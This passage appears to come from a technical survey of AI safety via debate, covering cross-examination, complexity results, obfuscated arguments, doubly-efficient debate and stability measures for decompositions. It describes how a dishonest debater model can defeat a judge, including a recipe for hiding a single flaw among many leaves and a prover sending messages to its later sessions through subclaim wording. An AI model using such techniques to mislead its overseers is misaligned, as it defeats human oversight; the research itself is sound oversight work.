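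An invalid split lets the prover get around the rule completely. Suppose the prover replaces the list of four colours with a list of twelve, one for each end of each edge, so that "the colour of A as an end of AB" and "the colour of A as an end of AC" are separate entries. It answers each question in a fresh session, always gives the same answer, and gives the two ends of every edge different colours. All six leaves pass. The prover's list is consistent, but it doesn't prove the claim, because nothing requires the three entries for A to agree. To make the split valid, the tree would need more leaves that compare these entries, and one of those leaves would fail. Alternatively, the parties could decide before the debate what each position means. In a program's trace, the program determines this, since position 3 is whatever step 3 writes.

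The prover chooses how to word its subclaims, and many different subclaims may serve equally well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the possibility that debaters hide information in them as an open problem. Such information can't influence the bits at the leaf as long as the text of the subclaims never enters the fresh sessions. If a developer included that text to make a question easier to understand, the prover would have a way to send messages to its later sessions.

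### From separated provers to fixed proofs

Complexity theorists met the same problem decades before anyone applied it to AI. In *On the power of multi-prover interactive protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser (1994) studied a checker who questions several provers that can't communicate, a model that Ben-Or and colleagues had developed in 1988. They showed that this model is equivalent to one in which the checker consults an untrusted oracle. Such an oracle is like a fixed table of answers, which may be false but don't depend on earlier questions. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, who credit the basic results to both groups, then showed how powerful such a checker is.

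The colouring example shows how separating the provers can take the place of a fixed table. The checker picks one of the six edges at random and asks one prover for the colours at both ends. It then picks one of those ends at random and asks a separate prover for its colour. The checker accepts if the first prover's two colours differ and the separate prover's colour matches the one the first prover gave for that end.

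The separate prover sees only one vertex, so its possible answers make up a single colouring, which fails on at least one edge. Suppose it colours both A and D red. If the checker picks AD, the prover who sees the edge must give two different colours, so at least one of them isn't red. The checker picks this edge with probability $\tfrac{1}{6}$, and then has at least a $\tfrac{1}{2}$ chance of picking an end where the provers disagree. It therefore catches the lie with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{12}$, and it can repeat the test until a liar has almost no chance of passing.

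A single prover who remembers the whole conversation can convince an efficient checker of the answers to problems in PSPACE. Separated provers extend this to NEXP. Barnes and colleagues reported the same gain for debate when they added cross-examination, and the reason is similar. A proof for a problem in NEXP may be too long for anyone to read, so the checker can only sample it, and the samples are useful only if they all come from the same proof.

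*Lecture 26*, a set of course notes by Apon, contrasts questioning an adaptive, all-powerful prover with checking a proof by reading a constant number of its bits. The best-known result about the second method is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which shows how to rewrite a proof so that a checker who reads three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing that the statement is false. The rewriting spreads the effect of any error over the whole proof. The theorem assumes that the rewritten proof exists before the checker chooses the bits. A prover who saw the three positions first could supply three bits that are consistent with each other.

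Only part of this theory carries over to debates with human judges. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem and the result about a single prover and PSPACE both become false when the computation may consult a black box, which is how debate theory treats human judgement. A protocol can still make the prover's answers come from one fixed proof, but it has no general way to spread an error through that proof, so it needs some other way to find one wrong step among a million.

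### Cross-examining copies of a debater

Cross-examination brought separated provers into debate by letting a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. Barnes and colleagues introduced it in their 2020 write-up and credit a conversation with Chelsea Voss for inspiring it. Their rules let a debater ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

The write-up's example of a long computation, whose states are too large to describe exactly, shows how the copies make the opponent commit itself. The honest debater considers what a copy from the start of the debate would answer if asked for any single bit of any state. If, for each bit, the copy gives the same value more than half the time, these values together describe every state exactly, although nobody has written them down. They form an implicit proof, though the write-up doesn't use the term.

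The honest debater is a copy of its opponent and, in this model, has unlimited computing power, so it knows what these values are. It can choose the faulty half at every split until only one wrong step remains. If the dishonest debater sticks to the values its earlier copy would give, the judge sees a wrong step. If it changes one of the bits to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the earlier copy for that bit several times and is very likely to get an answer that contradicts the new one.

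Cross-examination and the final-round rule use isolation differently. In cross-examination, the debater makes its claims in the open debate, and the judge can compare them with the answer of an isolated copy that remembers everything up to the moment it was made. In the last round of prover-estimator debate, the answers from the fresh sessions are themselves the proof, so there is no earlier statement to compare them with. Isolation there keeps the prover from adapting its answers, so a false claim must leave at least one bad leaf.

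People are much harder to isolate than programs. Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, with one member of each leaving the room before the debate starts. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed its meaning, the opponent's absent partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and tries to guess which came from the partner who was outside. A correct guess wins the debate, because it means that the later context changed the answer. The researchers had not tested this version. A reader objected that any team with less than an even chance of winning would want to challenge, since a blind guess is right half the time.

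Language models are easy to isolate from the debate. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally defined cross-examination as letting the debaters and the verifier (the program that applies the rules and consults the judge) query independent copies of either debater that can't communicate with each other. For language models, they suggest running several copies or, more efficiently, querying the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. Prover-estimator debate later used the second method in its final round.

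The main 2023 protocol, however, doesn't need an implicit proof. The prover writes out the whole trace, the opponent points to a step, and the verifier reads only the bits that step uses. The prover can't change the trace after writing it, so an honest prover may choose any valid proof and never has to reproduce it from memory. The protocol can also handle randomness. In a version for uncertain human judgements, each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from an isolated copy of the other. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the part after the decimal point, which is fair as long as one of them was random and independent of the other. The prover uses the result to set the next bit of the trace, and every later step reads that same bit.

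The drawback is that the prover has to write out the entire argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that, for a pull request, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Prover-estimator debate avoids that work by going back to recursion. The opponent then has no written text to point to, so the rule about fresh sessions has to replace it.

### When every subquestion has an answer of its own

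Li and colleagues reach a well-defined verdict without any implicit proof. Every node in their trees is a yes-or-no question with its own correct answer, and the prover's stated answer doesn't change the question the judge answers at a leaf. A dishonest prover gains nothing by answering the same question differently on different paths, since one of the answers must be wrong. An honest prover doesn't need to remember which proof it chose, because two correct answers to a yes-or-no question always agree.

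This approach needs a different tree for the colouring claim. "Do A and D have different colours?" has no answer until somebody chooses a colouring, so the question has to include the colours. In any valid colouring, A, B and C would have three different colours. It doesn't matter which is which, so we can make A red, B blue and C green. The claim is then true if at least one of three colourings is valid: D red, D blue or D green. The top aggregator is therefore OR, which returns 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Below it, the claim that a particular colouring is valid splits into six questions that include the colours, such as "if A is red and D is red, do their colours differ?"

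The judge answers no to one question in each group: AD when D is red, BD when D is blue and CD when D is green. Each AND returns 0, so the OR does too. The prover can see the whole debate but cannot change any of these answers.

Four colours fit easily into a question, but in a graph with a million vertices, a subclaim containing the whole colouring would be far too long for the judge to read. A short question about vertices 7 and 12 would have no definite answer, because it wouldn't specify the colouring. The prover could instead ask whether a given colouring of a few vertices can be extended to the whole graph. That question has a definite answer, but it may be extremely hard to find, and the completeness theorem of Li and colleagues requires the prover to be able to answer every question in the tree. With an implicit proof, the judge only has to compare the colours of vertices 7 and 12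 in a colouring too long to fit in any single question.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues includes both designs. In one protocol, the prover states the full contents of the program's memory at the midpoint of the computation. The claim about each half is then true or false regardless of what happens in the rest of the debate, but the verifier has to check a complete description of the memory at every split. In the protocol with a written trace, the verifier reads only what a single step needs, however much memory the program uses.

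The choice between the two designs therefore depends on how much each part of an argument relies on the others. The claim "This paper's analysis is correct" has the same answer in every debate, so a vote among papers suits the approach of Li and colleagues well. In a long argument about a contract or a codebase, a claim may rely on dozens of definitions and conventions introduced elsewhere. The prover can either repeat all of them in every subclaim, which makes the subclaims longer and harder to judge, or leave them in an implicit proof, but then it must give exactly the same definitions each time it is asked for them in a fresh session.

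## Soundness when the opponent can find the false step, and when it cannot

In the original form of recursive debate, the opponent chooses which subclaim to debate next. The soundness argument for these rules is an induction on a point made earlier, that a prover who gives a wrong answer to a claim must also give a wrong answer to at least one of its subclaims. With $L$ for the correct answers and $a$ for the prover's,

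$$a(x) \neq L(x) \quad \text{implies} \quad a(y_i) \neq L(y_i) \text{ for some } i.$$

The opponent chooses such a subclaim at every split. After $d$ choices the debate reaches a leaf where the prover's answer is wrong, and the judge rules against the prover.

The induction assumes that every decomposition is valid, that the opponent can find a wrongly answered subclaim at every split, and that the judge answers the leaf correctly. If any one of these assumptions fails, a false claim can win.

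Irving and colleagues describe a case in which validity fails although every step looks fine. The prover claims to show a typical run of a simulation with random noise, but picks the noise itself. It can choose values that are each plausible but together lead to an outcome with almost no chance of happening. Similarly, a hundred coin tosses are very unlikely to all come up heads, but nobody can object to any single toss that does. The opponent knows the simulation run is not typical but can't point to a false step.

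Soundness depends mostly on the opponent, because the judge answers only one question per debate while the opponent has to choose correctly $d$ times in a row. A judge who misjudges 5% of leaves lets a false claim through in about 5% of debates. If only one leaf is false and the opponent makes the right choice nine times in ten, it reaches that leaf in 53% of debates when $d = 6$ and in only 12% when $d = 20$.

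An opponent can always find the false half of a run if it can repeat the prover's work. In one 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover states the program's memory at the midpoint of a run of $T$ steps. The opponent runs the program from the start to the midpoint and compares the result with the stated midpoint, then runs it from the stated midpoint and compares the result with the stated end. If the prover's final state is false, at least one comparison fails, and the opponent chooses that half. This takes $T$ steps in the first round, and the number halves each round, so the total stays below $2T$. The recursion greatly reduces the judge's work, but the opponent still does about as much computing as the program itself.

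### What debaters with unlimited computing power can prove

The 2018 theory avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters can compute anything and only the judge has limits. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time program $H$, which takes at most $n^c$ steps on a question of length $n$, for some fixed $c$. They ask which questions such a judge can settle after hearing a given number of statements.

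Their example of a two-statement debate is choosing a holiday destination. The judge can compare any two places but cannot survey them all. The prover names a place, and the opponent wins by naming a better one. If both play perfectly, the prover can win only by naming the best place, although the judge compares just one pair. The prover can win if there is an $x$ such that, for every reply $y$, the judge prefers $x$ to $y$. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every".

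| Statements the judge hears | When the prover can win | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q) = 1$ | P |
| One | there is an $x$ with $H(q, x) = 1$ | NP |
| Two | there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $H(q, x, y) = 1$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Polynomially many | there is an $x_0$ such that for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$, and so on | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in $n$, however long it runs. A program with 100 bits of memory has $2^{100}$ possible memory states, so it can run for about $10^{30}$ steps before repeating one. Repeatedly halving such a run reaches a single step in only 100 rounds. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

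Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play in a polynomial-length debate gives the correct answer. The proof takes one line, because complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form in the last row of the table. The prover chooses the "there is" statements and the opponent chooses the "for every" statements. If the answer is yes, the prover has a good reply to whatever the opponent says, and if the answer is no, the opponent has a good reply to whatever the prover says.

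A debater may have a good reply available but be unable to compute it. In the prime-counting debate, an honest prover has to know exactly how many primes there are below $2^n$. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, which for $n = 200$ is $2^{100}$, far beyond any existing computer. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies only and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that human supervision need not be the bottleneck, so the limits would come from the models and the training.

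A polynomial-time judge might still have to read the entire debate. *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, therefore defines debate query complexity as the smallest total number of bits that a judge must inspect, across the question and the transcript, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. Its main theorem shows that a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed string of advice added for each length of question.

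To get down to so few bits, the debaters hold their debate as before and then argue about the judge's reasoning. A circuit of $m$ logic gates can compute the judge's decision. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the pointer, which takes $\log m$ bits, and the values of that gate and its two inputs, for a total of $\log m + 3$ bits.

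No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, could read at most $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible runs. If each of the $n$ bits of the question can affect the answer, $2^\ell$ must be at least $n$, so $\ell$ must be at least $\log n$. A judge who picks positions at random and errs up to a third of the time still needs to read at least $\log n - 3$ bits.

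The paper estimates that the judge must check around 20 bits for a question of a million bits, whatever the problem. That figure is exact only as a lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit, so a circuit with $n^2$ gates would need about 43 bits, which is still tiny. However, the model counts only the bits, not the effort of judging them, and it has no human-judgement oracle. It still assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper lists limited debaters as an open problem.

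### Both debaters know the claim is false

Debaters with limited computing power can face obfuscated arguments, in which the opponent knows that the top claim is false but can't tell which subclaim is false. The standard example is about prime numbers, and a small version fits on the eight-leaf tree used earlier for a program's trace.

Suppose the prover claims that 91 is prime. If 91 were composite, it would have a factor from 2 to 9, because two factors of 10 or more would multiply to at least 100. The prover therefore splits its claim into "91 has no factor from 2 to 5" and "91 has no factor from 6 to 9", joined by AND, and keeps halving the ranges until each leaf covers one number. Every split is valid, and the judge can settle any leaf with one division. The only false leaf is the one about 7, since $91 = 7 \times 13$.

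We can know that 91 is composite without knowing its factors. If 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. This calculation does not show whether 91 has a factor from 2 to 5 or from 6 to 9. The Miller-Rabin test refines the same idea and works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

For 91, the opponent can try all eight numbers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) instead uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. Its smaller factor is among roughly $2^{1024}$ candidates. The debate would still be short, with about 1,024 halvings and one division for the judge. But an opponent who could name the false half every time would have found the factor by the end, so a reliable way to win this debate would be a way to factor the number. No known method does that efficiently,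 and RSA encryption depends on the lack of one.

The decompositions in this debate are valid and the judge makes no mistakes, but the false claim wins because the opponent can't tell which half is false. This doesn't contradict the theorem about PSPACE, which assumes an opponent who could factor the number.

Making the debaters equally strong doesn't help either. Irving and colleagues worried that a stronger prover might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and suggested using the same network for both debaters. They also considered letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which, they wrote, would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But in the primality debate, the prover doesn't know where the factor is, so seeing all of its activations would only confirm what the opponent already knows, that the number is composite.

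The opponent could try to win with its own argument. It could run a primality test, then prove that the test is reliable from a lemma and the claim that the lemma implies reliability. But as Barnes and Christiano point out, the prover can then complain, as the opponent did, that one of these steps must be wrong but it can't tell which. The judge now has two long arguments, each with a critic who can't locate a flaw. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

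Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest side could explain that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test should be much easier than factoring a huge number, so the critic's failure to find a mistake is stronger evidence than a failure to find factors. They offer the example as a simple illustration of a problem they had met in harder forms.

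### The odds of a lucky guess

An opponent who guesses at every split finds the error in the eight-step trace in one debate out of eight. In general, if the tree has $q$ subclaims at each split, depth $d$ and a single false leaf, the chance of reaching that leaf is

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^d = \frac{1}{q^d}.$$

With $q = 10$ and $d = 6$, this is one in a million. The tree isn't especially large, since six levels with ten supporting points per claim are enough to produce a million leaves.

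Repeating the debate doesn't help much, because it would take about 693,000 independent debates for an even chance of hitting the false leaf at least once. In training, the risk would barely change the prover's average reward. If a win is worth 1 and a loss $-1$, an honest prover averages 1 and a prover with an obfuscated argument averages 0.999998. Any small advantage of the false answer, such as taking less work to produce, outweighs this difference.

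Random choices catch false arguments that have many false leaves. If a tenth of the leaves are false, 22 debates give a 90% chance of finding a false one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, we can trust an argument only if random checking would work. The argument must be small enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could overturn it. They believe that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

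### Obfuscated arguments in debates between people

The debates that Barnes and Christiano ran suggest that ordinary questions are unsafe too, not only problems that cryptographers chose for their difficulty, like the one in the primality example. People debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics than they did. The first judges, hired through an online service, often paid little attention or reasoned poorly. The team then screened for people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right but at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could not work out the physics themselves.

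The team changed the rules as dishonest debaters found ways around them. When debaters gave evasive answers, the team made both sides state explicit claims and objections, one of which became the subject of the next round. Some debaters then kept steering the debate back to the same question so that it never reached a leaf. In response, the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. It added cross-examination to catch debaters who changed what they meant. None of these changes helped against obfuscated arguments.

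As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits of each tree, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without going through every node.

They looked for features that would distinguish the dishonest trees from the honest ones. The dishonest trees don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but an honest expert's argument often doesn't either, because the expert may have relied on intuition that the judge doesn't share. The dishonest trees are also long, and a single error anywhere would invalidate them, but the honest trees turned out to be much the same. Two of the honest trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half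 of the tree written out, and the widest disagreement at any leaf was between near certainty and 96%.

If 30 claims each have a 96% chance of being true, independently of each other, the chance that all of them are true is only $0.96^{30}$, or about 29%. The judge therefore has to be able to tell 96% from certainty. Barnes and Christiano estimated that a judge would often need to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

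This evidence shows that people can construct such arguments, but not how often the arguments would win, since Barnes and Christiano report no win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the team replied that nobody had tested this systematically. In debates without fixed rules, it was less clear that obfuscation helped the dishonest side much, since that side could already change the subject or misread its opponent.

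The same reader proposed a remedy: a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they worried that an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many problems and sensing that one approach will get messy. Debate can check step-by-step reasoning, but it is poorly suited to knowledge picked up from patterns in many examples.

### A recipe for hiding the flaw

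Barnes and Christiano also describe a general method by which a debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw will end up. The debater picks a related statement that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the statement is true and that it implies the answer, defends each of these claims the same way, and so on.

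In formal logic, we can trace the flaw exactly. Let $F$ be the false claim and $A$ a statement with an even chance of being true. The prover asserts $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". Because $F$ is false, the implication is true only when $A$ is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is wrong. Someone who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which.

The prover now picks another such statement $B$ to defend $A$, and a statement $C$ to defend "$A$ implies $F$". This gives four leaves:

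1. $B$ implies $A$.
2. If $B$ implies $A$, then $A$ is true.
3. $C$ implies that $A$ implies $F$.
4. If $C$ implies that $A$ implies $F$, then $A$ implies $F$.

| $A$ | Statement that decides between the two remaining leaves | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| False | $B$ is true | 1 |
| False | $B$ is false | 2 |
| True | $C$ is true | 3 |
| True | $C$ is false | 4 |

If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Each further level doubles the number of leaves, but exactly one is still false. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and even the person who built the argument can only guess which one is false. The judge may be able to settle any single leaf, given some time, but to find the false leaf the opponent would have to settle the truth of the chosen statement at every level.

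This works in formal logic even if $A$ has nothing to do with $F$. In a debate before a person, irrelevant statements would look odd, so the debater needs ones that an honest expert might also use. Finding them takes skill, and the recipe doesn't show that suitable statements exist for every question. Barnes and Christiano found enough such statements in physics to stop expecting debate to verify arguments of unlimited size. In their analogy with complexity theory, if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient checker using random numbers can verify.

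### Writing the whole argument down

Obfuscation works because the tree is too big for the opponent to search. Doubly-efficient debate, the repair that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, restricts the prover to arguments that the opponent can search completely. This is the protocol with a written trace, in which the opponent points to one step and the judge checks it.

To argue that 91 is prime, the prover would have to write eight lines, including "7 does not divide 91". The opponent tries each division in turn and finds that the line about 7 is false. For RSA-2048, the prover would need about $2^{1024}$ lines, so it can't submit this argument. It would have to find a shorter proof that the number is prime, and any such proof must contain an error that the opponent can find by checking each line.

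Theorem 7.1 of the 2023 paper covers questions for which a "yes" has a witness $w$, which is a proposed solution together with its justification, such as a draft contract with an explanation of each clause. A procedure $M$ checks the witness in $T$ steps, some of which require a human judgement. Some witness passes exactly when the correct answer is "yes". The prover writes a witness and the whole trace of $M$ checking it, and the opponent names a step.

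To see why this is sound, suppose no witness passes. The true trace then ends in 0, and the prover has to write one that ends in 1. Every bit before the first difference between the two traces is correct, so the step at that place had correct inputs and produced the wrong output. The opponent finds this step by running $M$ on the prover's witness and comparing the traces.

The opponent has to name the step where the error enters, because later steps can be correct given the values they read. Suppose step 3 should write 0, the prover writes 1, and step 5 copies the bit from step 3. Step 5 then writes 1, which differs from the true trace, but it has copied its input correctly. The prover wins if the opponent names step 5, so the opponent has to name step 3.

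The theorem guarantees that the honest side always wins. If each question to the human is $l$ bits long, the costs are as follows.

| Who | Cost | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debaters, given the witness | $O(T)$ time | the length of the whole argument |
| Verifier | $O(l \log T)$ time | mainly the length of one question |
| Human judge | $O(1)$ questions | nothing, it is constant |

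The paper illustrates this with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The prover plans the review, searches for studies, and decides which ones to exclude because they have clear methodological flaws, quoting the relevant text each time. Suppose there are 400 studies and five judgements to make about each. The prover writes down all 2,000 judgements with its reasons, and the opponent goes through them and stops at one. A person then looks at that one study. (The paper's own version lets human raters disagree with each other, so the prover states probabilities instead of firm answers.)

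A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post had suggested much the same thing, with both debaters writing out detailed arguments in advance and quoting from each other's. The team agreed that this works. Barnes and Christiano had also remarked that with enough computing power to check every step, one could drop the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check the full proof. The 2023 protocol has the advantage over such a checker that a real person judges the disputed step, so the training reward depends on that person's decision and not only on a model's imitation.

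The opponent must still recognise the wrong step when it sees it, and in a long trace it must do so very reliably. Suppose a trace has a million steps with one real error, and the opponent mistakes one correct step in a thousand for an error. If the real error and the roughly thousand false alarms all look equally suspicious, the opponent picks the real error in about one debate in a thousand. The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes the debaters can consult the human-judgement oracle directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and leave open whether debaters with an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

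The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the argument the prover must write. For a tree with a billion leaves, a prover in recursive debate writes two subclaims at each of 30 halvings. In doubly-efficient debate, the prover writes all billion steps and the opponent checks them, for every question used in training. The two methods need about the same human effort, and doubly-efficient debate saves only human time compared with ordinary review. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that recursive debate in its original form is either unsound or has to expand the entire tree, which takes as much work as writing everything down.

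For some questions, the full argument is too long to write down. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in a thousand steps that no person can follow. If each step takes a thousand readable steps to justify, the full argument has a million, and if each of those needs a thousand more, it has a billion. The system could then find the answer but would be unable to submit the proof. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether some protocol could give the honest debater an efficient strategy without requiring a readable transcript of the whole computation.

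## Stable arguments: how much error a claim can absorb

A tree with a billion leaves is too large to search, but an opponent doesn't have to search it if a false claim at the top always means that many subclaims below are false. Barnes and Christiano asked for arguments that only a large number of flaws could overturn. The two most recent protocols measure this robustness with a number, $\rho$, and require the prover to keep $\rho$ small.

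### From errors in subclaims to an error in the claim

Take a claim with $q$ subclaims, and let $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_q)$ be their correct answers and $\phi$ the aggregator. Now replace the correct answers with uncertain ones, $Z_1, \ldots, Z_q$, each of which is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The errors may be related in any way. They may always occur together, never occur together, or be independent. In the July 2026 version of the paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the decomposition $\rho$-stable if the claim's answer still changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$:

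$$\Pr\big[\phi(Z) \neq \phi(z)\big] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and the aggregator is a majority vote, which needs 50 papers. The vote changes only if at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the average number of wrong answers among them is at most $66\varepsilon$. Since each change requires at least 17 wrong answers, the vote changes with probability at most $\tfrac{66}{17}\varepsilon$, or about $3.9\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues use shares instead of counts: two thirds of the papers are in favour and a sixth of all the papers must flip, which gives $\tfrac{2}{3} \div \tfrac{1}{6} = 4$.

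If only 50 of the 99 papers are in favour, one error is enough, and the same calculation gives $\rho = 50$. An AND over $q$ true subclaims also fails after one error, so $\rho = q$. For any rule that needs at least $m$ yes answers and has $k \geq m$ of them,

$$\rho = \frac{k}{k - m + 1}.$$

| Argument | Errors needed to change the answer | $\rho$ | Worst case if each answer is wrong 1% of the time |
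|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | about 3.9 | 3.9% |
| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| AND over 99 true subclaims | 1 | 99 | 99% |

The last column assumes the most damaging pattern of errors. For the AND, errors occur one at a time, spread evenly over the subclaims, so that each one overturns the result. Independent errors would overturn it 63% of the time. For the vote with 66 in favour, either exactly 17 answers are wrong at once or none are. Independent errors at the same rate would overturn it less than once in a trillion cases.

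Stability depends on the answers as well as the rule. An AND with a single false subclaim returns 0, and only an error on that subclaim can change the result, so $\rho = 1$. An argument that all 99 functions in a pull request are correct is unstable, but an argument that the code is wrong needs only one broken function.

Scientists already run a weaker form of this test. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, they often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this practice as a precedent. The check reveals that a 50-to-49 vote is fragile, but it misses a 52-to-47 vote, which survives the loss of any one study even though three errors would overturn it. The $\rho$ of the 52-to-47 vote is $\tfrac{52}{3}$, or about 17.

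### Fractional block sensitivity

For votes and ANDs, counting errors is enough to find $\rho$. For an arbitrary aggregator, some combinations of errors change the answer and others don't, and the subclaims may matter to different degrees. Li and colleagues use a measure from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. A set $B$ of subclaims is a sensitive block if flipping all the answers in $B$, and no others, changes the answer to the claim. Fractional block sensitivity is the value of a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all sums. It gives each sensitive block a weight $w_B \geq 0$ and makes the total as large as possible:

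$$\text{maximise } \sum_B w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{B \text{ containing } i} w_B \leq 1 \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights $t_i \geq 0$ on the subclaims and makes their total as small as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \text{ in } B} t_i \geq 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

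*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing and the second as hitting. Packing fits in as many blocks as possible without overloading any subclaim, and hitting spreads weight over the subclaims so that every block receives at least one unit of weight. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits the measure to a 2013 paper by Tal, which also showed that the two problems always have the same value.

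Both problems can be solved by hand for the vote with 66 papers in favour. For the dual, we can give each of the 66 a weight of $\tfrac{1}{17}$ and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1, and the total over all papers is $\tfrac{66}{17}$. For the first problem, we can arrange the 66 papers in a circle and give a weight of $\tfrac{1}{17}$ to each of the 66 blocks of 17 consecutive papers. Each paper lies in exactly 17 blocks, so it carries a load of 1, which the constraint allows, and the total is again $\tfrac{66}{17}$. The total of a packing can't exceed that of a valid hitting, so both solutions are optimal.

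This works only with fractional weights. Whole-number weights allow only blocks that don't overlap, and 66 papers contain just three separate blocks of 17. That gives ordinary block sensitivity, which would understate the risk as 3.

The same two sets of weights show why fractional block sensitivity equals $\rho$. Let $B$ be the random set of subclaims whose answers are wrong. If the claim's answer changes, $B$ is a sensitive block, so its weights $t_i$ add up to at least 1. The probability of a change is therefore at most the average weight of $B$:

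$$\Pr[\text{change}] \leq \sum_i t_i \Pr[i \text{ is wrong}] \leq \varepsilon \sum_i t_i.$$

We can show that no smaller $\rho$ works by using the best packing to choose the errors. For each block $B$, exactly the answers in $B$ are wrong with probability $\varepsilon w_B$, and with the remaining probability no answer is wrong. This requires $\varepsilon$ to be small enough that the block probabilities add up to at most 1. By the packing constraint, each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, while the claim's answer changes with probability $\varepsilon \sum_B w_B$. The two programs have the same value, so the two bounds are equal.

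The weights $t_i$ also tell an opponent where to look, which is how the protocol of Li and colleagues uses them.

### What the correction changed

The June 2025 preprint of Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. An estimator takes the subclaims in order and assigns each a probability of being true, given the answers to the earlier ones. The preprint called an argument stable if changing each of these probabilities by less than $\varepsilon$ changed the probability of the claim by less than $\rho\varepsilon$, with $\rho$ below 1. Its main theorem used $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the bound on the error had to halve from the subclaims to the claim.

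Three papers that all support a claim can meet this condition. If each has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of whether the earlier ones were wrong, then the chance that at least two are wrong is at most 2.8%. The majority is therefore wrong at most 2.8% of the time, compared with up to 10% for a single paper.

A footnote to the July 2026 version acknowledges an error in the preprint's main theorem. The preprint's completeness proof does have a gap where it uses this definition. In the protocol, a random draw turns each of the estimator's probabilities into a yes or no before the estimator gives the next one. Suppose all three papers support the claim, but the estimator gives the first a 10% chance of failing and, if it fails, gives the other two a 100% chance of failing. In nine draws out of ten, the first answer comes out right, the estimator's next two probabilities are exactly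 correct, and the prover sees no estimate that is off by more than 10%. In those draws, the proof applies the stability condition as if all the conditional probabilities were accurate, including those for answers that were not drawn. That would put the estimator's overall error about the majority below 5%. The error is actually 10%, because in the remaining one draw in ten the estimator is certain that the other two papers fail when both support the claim.

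The 2026 version instead bounds each subclaim's marginal probability of error, meaning its chance of being wrong considered on its own. In the example, each paper has a 10% chance of failing, so the new definition covers this estimator and every other way of linking the errors.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ | each subclaim's probability, given the earlier answers | each subclaim's probability on its own |
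| Range of $\rho$ | between 0 and 1 | 1 or more |
| Three papers in favour, $\varepsilon$ = 10% | the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time | the majority is wrong at most 15% of the time |

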